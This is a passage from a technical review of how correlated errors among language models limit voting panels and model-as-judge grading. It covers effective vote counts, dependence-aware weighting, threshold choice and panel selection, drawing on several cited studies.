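- 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic mistake
- 357 short programs, of which 157 fail an official test
- 400 answers to general questions, some of them true and some popular misconceptions

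Each model voted four times on each item, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes. Twenty of the models were open-weight, with up to 35 billion parameters. The average latent correlation between open-weight models from different families was 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from 0.24 to 0.85.

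A latent correlation of 0.6 represents nearly the same amount of dependence as Kohli's phi of 0.39, although the number is much higher. Kohli's judges were wrong on about 32% of the MNLI items, and at that error rate a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a phi of 0.40 under the one-factor normal model. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks and most of the models were different. Still, the two studies give no reason to think that one set of models was much more dependent than the other.

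These averages cover only 363 combinations of a model pair and a task, a little over half of those possible, because Li and Hai required both models to approve between 5% and 95% of the items in each state. The averages therefore exclude models that are useless or nearly perfect at the task.

Repeated samples from one model were nearly identical. At a temperature of 0.7, the median latent correlation between them was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, and a majority vote of three samples hardly reduced the expected loss. The models answered with a single word, which gives samples few ways to differ.

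### Does it help to choose models from different developers?

A natural precaution is to take each model on a panel from a different developer. The studies disagree about how much this helps.

| Study and items | Difference if two models share a developer or family | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | +6.6 percentage points | Same wrong answer when both err |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | +2.2 percentage points | Same wrong answer when both err |
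| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, MNLI | +0.05 | Phi |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, RewardBench | +0.11 | Phi |
| Li and Hai | −0.06 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.06) | Latent correlation on items that deserve rejection |

Kim and colleagues' estimates hold the models' accuracy constant. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. Kohli's panel had only two pairs from the same family, so the differences in the table are rough. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI each combined judges from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes was 1.93, lower than the 2.09 that seven of the nine judges give on average.

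In Li and Hai's raw averages, by contrast, the latent correlation was lower within families (0.48) than between them (0.60). But these groups are hard to compare, because most of the possible pairs within a family come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and differ greatly in ability. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai could not detect a difference in correlation between the two kinds of pair. They calculated their interval by resampling whole models, which accounts for each model appearing in many pairs.

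The two results may be compatible because Li and Hai, using yes/no items, measured whether two models fail on the same items, while Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that both fail choose the same wrong option. Models from one developer could fail together no more often than models from different developers and still make the same mistake when they do.

Kuai and colleagues measured both kinds of overlap in 18 models on 1,000 biology and psychology questions, after adjusting for difficulty and for tempting wrong options. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B overlapped most on both measures. Their joint-failure score was 0.053, or about five more joint failures per 100 questions than expected, with easier questions weighted more heavily. But the next highest score, 0.040, was for Llama 2 70B and Qwen1.5-110B, which come from different developers.

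All six pairs that can be formed from the three Llamas and Qwen1.5-110B have scores among the seven highest for joint failures. Judging by their names, all four are base models, which have not had the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. If so, whether a model has had this training may matter more for its shared failures than which developer made it. Kuai and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they caution that their method cannot identify causes.

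### Do better models err more alike?

In Kim and colleagues' regression, more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The figure rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. On Hugging Face the corresponding figures are 40%, 45% and 39%, so the effect there is small and appears mainly among the better models.

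Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to measure each model's average similarity to the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, overall and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

Differences in confidence could explain part of this trend. The two identical models in the earlier example had a CAPA of only 0.03 because they gave each chosen option a probability of 0.6. If both gave the same answers with a probability of 0.95, CAPA would be 0.73. So if more accurate models are also more confident, CAPA would rise even if their top answers overlapped no more. Goel and colleagues report that other similarity measures show the same trend, though less clearly, which suggests that confidence is not the whole explanation.

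A more serious problem is that better models get different questions wrong than weaker models do. Suppose 80% of the questions on a test are plain and 20% are tricky. On the plain questions, wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. On the tricky ones, 90% of wrong answers go to one tempting option and the rest are split evenly between the other two. Given the question, the models err independently and choose their wrong options independently.

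| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrong on plain questions | 50% | 5% |
| Each wrong on tricky questions | 80% | 60% |
| Each wrong overall | 56% | 16% |
| Phi between their errors | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 52% | 80% |
| Both wrong | 33% | 7% |

The stronger models look far more alike on both measures, although they share only the questions. They have learned to answer the plain questions, and nearly all their remaining errors are on the tricky ones.

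Goel and colleagues examined whether question difficulty could explain their trend. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder, but they call the analysis preliminary. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for some questions being harder than others.

How much of the dependence difficulty explains varies with how difficulty is measured. Kohli looked at the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, and the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to a phi of about 0.30. So most of the dependence remained on items that people find clear. But difficulty explained much more of the dependence when Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so human disagreement probably misses some of what makes items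 hard for models.

Wrong reference labels could also produce the trend. Suppose 5% of the labels on a four-option test are wrong, and models err independently and spread their errors evenly over the three incorrect options. Two models with a true error rate of 40% would then give the same answer on 37% of the questions that the test marks wrong for both. For two models with a true error rate of 5%, the figure would be 91%, because most of those questions would be ones that both models got right.

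Some of Kohli's reference labels may be wrong. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were among the third of items with the most human disagreement. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the reference label. Across three datasets, two labels had tied for first place on 28 items. Kohli changed the label on all 28, and the effective number of votes changed by at most 1.3%. But this test covered only exact ties, and many of the doubtful labels won narrowly.

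Li and Hai's programs don't have this problem, because every program labelled sound passes the official tests and every program labelled faulty fails at least one of them. The latent correlations still averaged at least 0.40 in absolute value in each of the eight combinations of task and true answer, including the two for programs, though random error inflates averages of absolute values somewhat. Bad labels therefore cannot explain why models' votes are dependent in general, but they could still explain why the dependence seems to grow with accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks.

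Tempting wrong options are the hardest of these explanations to exclude. Kuai and colleagues adjusted for them and still found that GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose the same wrong options more often than expected, with a score of 0.047. If independent models would choose the same wrong option on a fifth of the questions they both get wrong, this score amounts to about 29 extra matches per 1,000 questions.

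But the adjustment relies on the answers of the other 16 models, most of which were older and weaker. A nearly correct option may tempt only models that know the subject well, and the weaker models' answers would not reveal this. A wrong label would have the same effect, since the strongest models would agree on an answer that is marked wrong but is actually right. One would therefore expect the same result whether the best models shared a flaw or an accurate knowledge of the subject.

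The evidence therefore supports the claim that better models' recorded errors coincide more on these benchmarks, but it does not settle whether the models themselves are becoming more alike. Unless the labels are wrong, only the overlap in recorded errors matters for a panel's accuracy on similar questions. Whether the models are becoming more alike matters for predicting what will happen on new kinds of questions. To test this, experts could recheck the labels and then compare pairs of weak models with pairs of strong ones, using question sets chosen so that each pair has the same distribution of difficulty.

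Better models can still be the better choice when their errors are more similar. In the example, the two stronger models are both wrong on 7% of questions, while the two weaker ones are both wrong on 33%. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms that used the latest model from each of five companies hired the best applicants more often than firms that chose among all 20 models at random, even though the latest models were more correlated.

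### When one model grades another

Shared errors also matter when one model votes on whether another model's answer is right. If the judge compares the answer with its own, it approves every mistake that the two have in common. The judged accuracy then differs from the true accuracy by

P(both wrong, same answer) − P(graded model right, judge wrong).

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of four-option questions, the graded model on 60%, and both on 55%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases (the average on Helm), the judge approves 55% + 9% = 64% of the model's answers, four percentage points more than are correct. If they chose the same wrong option only a third of the time, as they would by picking at random among the three wrong options, the judge's estimate would happen to be exactly right.

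Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation when they used developers' best models as judges on Helm. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges did not see the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the graded model averaged 0.84 across the judges. Much of this correlation arises because good models are both more accurate and more similar to good judges. With accuracy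 held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Kuai and colleagues tested whether a dependence score from one set of questions predicts this bias on another. They measured the bias as the drop in how often a judge's approvals are correct when it grades a particular model. On questions about law and business, the bias had a rank correlation of 0.51 with their score for joint failures and 0.52 with their score for matching wrong answers. On mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

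The first score depends heavily on how much extra weight it gives to easy questions. Without extra weight, its correlation with the bias on the mathematics problems was 0.03. Only one of the six weightings Kuai and colleagues tried gave a significant result on those problems. The claim that the score predicts bias on a new kind of task therefore needs another test, with the weighting fixed in advance.

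### Models released in 2026

Li and Hai's panel included eight models accessed through online services, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all from 2026. When these models answered in one word with reasoning switched off, their average latent correlation was 0.90 on refuted claims and 0.78 on false answers to general questions. Eleven open-weight models averaged about 0.57 on the refuted claims. These results only tentatively suggest that stronger models are more dependent, because Li and Hai could estimate the correlation for just three of the eight models' 28 pairs on the claims and ten on the general questions.

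The firmest estimate comes from the test in which the models reasoned before voting. Li and Hai could then estimate all 28 pairs on the general questions, and the average for false answers was 0.76. For models that are right 80% of the time, this would correspond to a phi of about 0.51, so eight models would have about 1.7 effective votes. However, the false answers in this task are popular misconceptions, and some are bound to be more tempting than others. Models' votes may be less dependent when they judge the ordinary mistakes that a company wants its panel to catch.

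It is unclear whether reasoning makes votes more independent. For the eleven open-weight models, Li and Hai compared the same pairs with and without reasoning. Reasoning lowered the average latent correlation by 0.19 on refuted claims and by 0.11 on false answers, but on programs and mathematics the intervals for the change included zero. For the eight stronger models, the estimated changes were small, but the data were enough to reliably detect only changes of about 0.2 or more. In a separate check on five models, reasoning lowered the latent correlation between repeated samples of the same model from 1.00 to 0.80.

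Kohli found the opposite in the older panel of nine, where asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average phi on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Reasoning can help a model catch a mistake that others still make, but it can also lead several models to make the same faulty argument. Which happens more often may depend on the task.

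## What can a multi-model system do when its votes are not independent?

A system whose models share errors can combine their votes by a different rule, change the number of "yes" votes it requires, or change the panel of models. A new rule or threshold needs no further model calls but can use only the information already in the votes, while a different panel can add new information.

### Weights that allow for dependence

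Balasubramanian and colleagues combine votes without an answer key by fitting their Ising model with an iterative procedure like Dawid and Skene's. For six judges, the model has 43 unknowns if the numbers that describe pairs of judges can differ between true and false items, and 28 if they are the same. The factorisation has 13. Six yes/no votes give 63 free frequencies, which is more than the number of unknowns in either version. Four votes give only 15, too few for the 21 unknowns in the more flexible version.

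The six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, voted on whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is accurate.

| Task | Unlabelled items used for fitting | Majority vote | Factorised weights | Ising, same pair numbers in both states | Ising, different pair numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2,500 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
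| Toxicity | 3,000 | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 1,000 | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The version with the same pair numbers in both states is still a weighted vote. Better weights and a better threshold therefore account for six of the eight points gained over the factorised rule on relevance, and five of the seven on toxicity. On summaries, more than half of the gain came from letting the pair numbers differ between accurate and inaccurate summaries.

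A simple case shows how dependence changes a weight. Suppose some claims sound more plausible than others, whether or not they are true, and that plausibility follows a standard normal distribution. Let λⱼ be the amount by which one unit of plausibility raises judge j's log-odds of voting "yes". If the λ's are small, an expansion that Balasubramanian and colleagues derive implies that

correct weight of judge j ≈ factorised weight − λⱼ × Σ λₖdₖ,

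where the sum runs over the other judges and dₖ is again sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A judge loses weight by responding to plausibility in the same way as other informative judges. For example, suppose six judges are all right 80% of the time in both states, five have λ = 0.5, and the sixth ignores plausibility. The factorised rule gives each a weight of 2.77. The correct weights are about 2.2 for the five and 2.77 for the sixth, whose vote should therefore count about 1.3 times as much as any other.

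The comparison leaves out the best single judge. If one of the six judges alone was right on 90% of the relevance items, the Ising model was no more accurate than that judge. Its only advantage would be that it didn't need the labels required to identify the best judge.

### Why other methods gained less

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports much weaker results from three other methods. Dawid and Skene's procedure closed 10.5% of the gap between the majority vote and the independence baseline on AlphaNLI, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires labels, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets. The third method uses the matrix of phi coefficients to give less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli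 excludes this method from the headline figure of at most 11% because it is unstable.

The accuracy weights had almost no chance of helping. On MNLI the nine judges' accuracies range only from 64% to 72%, so the four best judges together weigh less than the other five, whether the weights are the accuracies themselves or the log weights from Ai and colleagues' formula. Such weights can never overturn an outright majority, so they can change the answer only when the votes split three ways.

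The votes amount to only about 2.2 independent ones, but this does not rule out a much better weighting scheme, as Kohli concludes it does. The effective number of votes describes the variance of an equally weighted average and does not limit how well other rules can do. The 25 voters with easy and hard items have fewer than three effective votes, but the best rule for them reduced the error rate from 20% to 7%. Kohli makes the same argument against CARE without testing it. CARE, a method by Jitian Zhao and colleagues (2025), models correlations between judges and reportedly reduces aggregation error by up to 25%.

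Ai and colleagues also use correlations between models. They use unlabelled answers to estimate how often one model gives each answer when another model gives a particular one, which they call second-order information. Their rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, calculates the expected number of votes for each answer if the other models had answered differently, then picks the answer whose actual votes exceed that number by the most.

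On yes/no questions with shuffled labels, this rule simplifies to a weighted vote in which each model's weight is its average rate of agreement with the others. In one of the paper's examples, two models are always right and two guess at random. The reliable models agree with the others two thirds of the time on average, and the guessers half the time. The reliable pair therefore outweighs the guessers in every two–two tie, and the rule is always right. A majority vote that breaks ties at random is right seven times in eight.

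Two further methods infer each model's accuracy, either from the agreement rates or by treating the rule's answers as correct, and convert it to a log weight. All three methods tend to give more weight to models that agree with the others, and that agreement can come from shared errors. The Ising model, by contrast, can give redundant judges less weight. Ai and colleagues' main theorems assume the factorisation, but an appendix extends their results to a more general setting.

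In tests by Ai and colleagues, the best of these methods beat the majority vote of four strong models by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Two of the three datasets had yes/no answers. On such questions, if the models agree with each other at least half the time, any three outweigh the fourth, so agreement weights can only break two–two ties. Reweighting did not fully make up for the addition of four weaker models, which lowered the best method's accuracy on every dataset, for example from 90.4% to 88.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions.

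Kuai and colleagues reweight three verifiers that judge whether another model's answer is correct. Each verifier's weight is proportional to

(competence)^κ × exp(−η₁ × overlap with the other verifiers − η₂ × overlap with the graded model).

The overlaps come from scores for joint failures and matching wrong answers. The researchers chose the settings on 500 questions and tested them on another 500. Majority voting was right on 84.7% of verdicts, weighting by competence alone on 88.1%, and the full formula on 88.2%. The penalties for dependence contributed only 0.1 points of the 3.5-point gain over majority voting that the paper reports. They also raised precision, the share of approved answers that are correct, from 89.1% to 89.6%.

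With three yes/no votes and a cut-off of half the total weight, any positive weights either reproduce the majority vote or let one verifier decide alone. If Kuai and colleagues kept that cut-off, the gain came entirely from cases where one verifier overruled the other two. A panel of three is therefore a poor test of whether discounting dependent votes helps.

To make the studies easier to compare, we can calculate what share of the majority vote's errors each rule removes. The table uses whichever rule did best on each dataset, which overstates how well all the methods perform.

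| Study and items | Majority vote | Best other rule | Errors removed | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, relevance | 80% | 90% | 50% | not given |
| Same, toxicity | 69% | 79% | 32% | not given |
| Same, summaries | 60% | 68% | 20% | not given |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, MNLI | 72.0% | 72.4% | 1% | 71.8% |
| Same, SNLI | 77.7% | 78.4% | 3% | 84.2% |
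| Same, AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 7% | 91.2% |
| Same, RewardBench | 92.7% | 94.1% | 19% | 95.5% |
| Ai and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 5% | 73.1% |
| Same, MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 10% | 91.0% |
| Same, ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 4% | 85.3% |

Kohli measures progress towards the accuracy that independent votes would reach, which may be unattainable for any rule that has only the dependent votes. This explains part of the contrast between Kohli's 11% and the Ising results, but not all of it, because the Ising model also removed a larger share of errors.

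The studies also differ in method and data, and Kohli did not test an Ising model. Six yes/no votes can form only 64 patterns, and Balasubramanian and colleagues had at least 1,000 items for fitting, whereas nine votes with three labels can form 19,683 patterns. A panel of six can also split three–three, which makes its plain majority vote a weaker baseline than that of a panel of nine. Fitting the Ising model to Kohli's votes on AlphaNLI and RewardBench, which have two answers each, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

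### Changing the threshold

A system that approves or rejects items can also change how many "yes" votes it requires. Li and Hai measure the loss from a threshold as

loss = P(reject | good item) + κ × P(accept | bad item).

Here κ is the ratio of bad to good items, multiplied by the loss from accepting a bad item relative to the loss from rejecting a good one.

The company's nine models all read the same document, which is misleading for one claim in ten. Suppose half the claims are true and accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, so κ is 4. If the votes were independent and each model erred 17% of the time, five "yes" votes against four would multiply the odds of truth by 0.83/0.17 = 4.9. That is more than 4, so the company would accept the claim. In fact, such a vote multiplies the odds by only 1.1, because the document is often misleading when the vote is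 that close. The company should therefore reject the claim.

| "Yes" votes required | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Loss at κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.494 |
| 6 | 10.7% | 9.1% | 0.473 |
| 7 | 14.8% | 7.4% | 0.443 |
| 8 | 30.3% | 4.4% | 0.477 |

Requiring seven votes reduces the loss by about 10%. The company does not need to know its costs exactly, because seven is the best threshold for any κ between 2.3 and 5.1. Li and Hai recommend this kind of check when κ is uncertain.

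The test used panels of three to nine votes, with κ between 0.25 and 4. Each panel's threshold was chosen on half of the items, and the loss was measured on the other half. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 for a majority vote, 52.50 for thresholds chosen as if votes were independent, and 50.77 for thresholds that took dependence into account.

The total reduction was about 16%, of which 82% came from choosing a threshold at all and 18% from modelling dependence. The dependence model chose a different threshold from the independence model in 41% of cases, but the average gain was only 1.73 units, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 2.33.

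Costs explain much of the larger part of the gain, but perhaps not all of it. The independence model also uses each panel member's approval rates, so it can correct for members that approve too readily even when both mistakes cost the same. The result also depends on the range of κ. A company for which both mistakes matter equally would probably gain less by giving up the majority vote than one with κ at 4. In the example with the misleading document, by contrast, the entire gain comes from modelling dependence.

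A system can also refer some items to a person instead of deciding them. Kohli's judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and the majority was right on 63.1% of those. Referring every split vote would let people correct up to 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have to review about two thirds of the items. The judges were unanimous on the other 29 errors, so no rule based on disagreement would catch them.

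### Choosing models for what they add

If models erred independently and were equally accurate on true and false statements, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate ones. Turkmen and colleagues prove this, and propose a different way to choose when errors are dependent. Their method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one whose vote provides the most new information about the truth. If a model's errors don't depend on which answer is true, the information gained by adding it is

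I(its vote; truth) − I(its vote; the panel's votes) + I(its errors; the panel's errors).

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The second term penalises redundant votes. The third offsets some of that penalty, because knowing how a model's errors relate to the others' helps interpret its vote.

Suppose the panel so far consists of one model that is right 80% of the time, and true and false statements are equally common.

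| Candidate | Information gained |
|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, a copy of the first model | 0 bits |
| Right 80% of the time, phi of 0.5 with the first model | 0.065 bits |
| Right 70% of the time, independent errors | 0.077 bits |
| Right 80% of the time, independent errors | 0.182 bits |

The independent model with 70% accuracy adds slightly more information than the dependent one with 80%. But none of these candidates makes a panel of two more accurate than 80%, because the second vote is never strong enough to outweigh the first. The second vote can only make the system's confidence more accurate.

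Turkmen and colleagues tested the method with 12 models on true/false versions of medical exam questions. Its panels of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On MMLU, its panels of four had an error rate of 14.4%, compared with 15.0% for the four most accurate models. Each difference is about a dozen statements per test set, but the error rates are averages over 30 combinations of temperature, run and data split.

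The method chose strong models from different developers. In one run on the medical questions, it picked GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas choosing by accuracy alone put four OpenAI models first. Latent correlations in this pool were around 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families, so mixing developers helped more than it did in Kohli's panel. Diversity alone was a poor basis for choosing models. Without its third term, the method picked GPT-4.1-nano as its third model, even though that model is right only 67% of the time, and the method's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

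Larger panels eventually did worse, partly because of how Turkmen and colleagues combine votes. They look up how often each pattern of votes occurred with each answer in 80% of the labelled data. On MMLU, 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, but only 8,000 statements were available to estimate these frequencies. The error rate with all 13 models was about 17.1%, higher than the best single model's.

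### Better than the average member, or better than the best?

Kohli cites a 2024 study by Pat Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. According to Kohli, that study compared panels with the average individual judge, so its result doesn't conflict with the finding that a panel can fail to beat its best member. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was 4.5 points more accurate than its average judge but only 0.2 points more accurate than its best.

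When a panel averages numerical scores, the squared error of the average equals the judges' average squared error minus the variance of their scores. The panel therefore beats its average member if the judges' scores differ, even without independence. Suppose an essay deserves a 6 and three judges give it 7, 8 and 9. Their average of 8 has a squared error of 4, while the judges' own squared errors are 1, 4 and 9, which average 4.67. The panel beats the average judge even though all three scores are too high, but it does worse than the judge who gave a 7. This guarantee does not extend to votes, because a majority can be less accurate than its average member.

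Panels can beat their best member too. Turkmen and colleagues' chosen panels did so slightly, with error rates of 16.3% and 14.4%, compared with about 16.9% and 15.0% for the best models in single runs. Ai and colleagues' weighted panels beat their best member on two of three datasets. With enough labels, a rule can at least match the best member by following it. Even without labels, a panel protects a system from relying on a single bad model.

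Letting unreliable models abstain is another way to change who votes. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) presents a jury theorem in which voters learn from feedback how reliable they are, and vote only if they are confident enough that they are right more than half the time. This removes weak voters but not shared errors, because the theorem assumes independent private judgements and gives each voter a single level of competence for all tasks. The voters who are right on 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones would learn that they are reliable overall and keep voting on the hard items. Abstention would help there only if voters decided item by item whether to abstain.

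### Different evidence and human reviewers

When a common cause makes votes dependent, a system can try to vary that cause. The nine models with the shared document produce a wrong majority on 9.9% of claims. Suppose the company instead gives each group of three models its own document, and each document is misleading for one claim in ten, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong on 3.7% of claims, although each model is still wrong on 17%. With nine separate documents, the majority is wrong on 1.0%. The improvement disappears if the documents all repeat the same mistaken study, so the company would have to check the documents' sources.

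A person who consults other evidence can help in the same way. When all nine models agree, they are wrong 3.7% of the time. If a tenth model reads the same document and agrees, the figure falls only to 3.3%. If a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time, independently of the models, agrees instead, it falls to 0.4%. Even a pharmacist who is right only 70% of the time would reduce it to 1.6% by agreeing. But the pharmacist's errors may not be independent of the models' if the pharmacist relies on the same document or sees the models' answers before deciding.

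These figures show how much independent evidence would help, but not whether real reviewers or tools provide it. Kohli considers it an open question whether panels of people and models, specialised training or different model architectures can make errors less correlated. He estimates that reducing the average phi from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 3.5 and close about half of the accuracy gap. The increase in effective votes follows from the formula, but the accuracy gain also depends on how errors coincide among three or more judges.

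### What to record and report

A system should store every model's vote on every item, because no one can later measure dependence from the majority's answers alone. If the models see each other's answers, the system should also keep the answer each model gave beforehand. It should record the model version, the prompt, and the documents and tools each model used, so that someone can trace joint errors to a common cause.

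It also needs a sample of items with known answers, separate from the sample used to choose models, weights or thresholds. The sample should include unanimous votes. From it, the operator can report:

- how often each model errs on true and on false items, and how often they err together
- the accuracy of the majority, the best single model and the independence baseline, with confidence intervals
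- how often unanimous answers are wrong
- the threshold in use and the costs that justify it.

Kohli recommends reporting the effective number of votes as well, and treating a panel's results with caution if that number is less than half the number of judges. The effective number is a useful summary, but whether a panel meets this cut-off depends on both its size and how dependent its judges are. At Kohli's average phi of 0.39, three judges have 1.68 effective votes and pass, while four have 1.84 and fail.

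For a system that uses an Ising model, Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest refitting the model from several random starting points and checking its probabilities against a small labelled set. A fit that changes with the starting point is not a safe basis for overruling the majority. Labels are also needed when a panel measures how good another model is. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

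Developers change their models, so a measurement of dependence can go out of date. Kuai and colleagues recommend repeating such audits across model versions. Anyone who replaces one model in a panel should repeat the audit even if the new model is more accurate, because its errors may coincide more often with the other models' errors.
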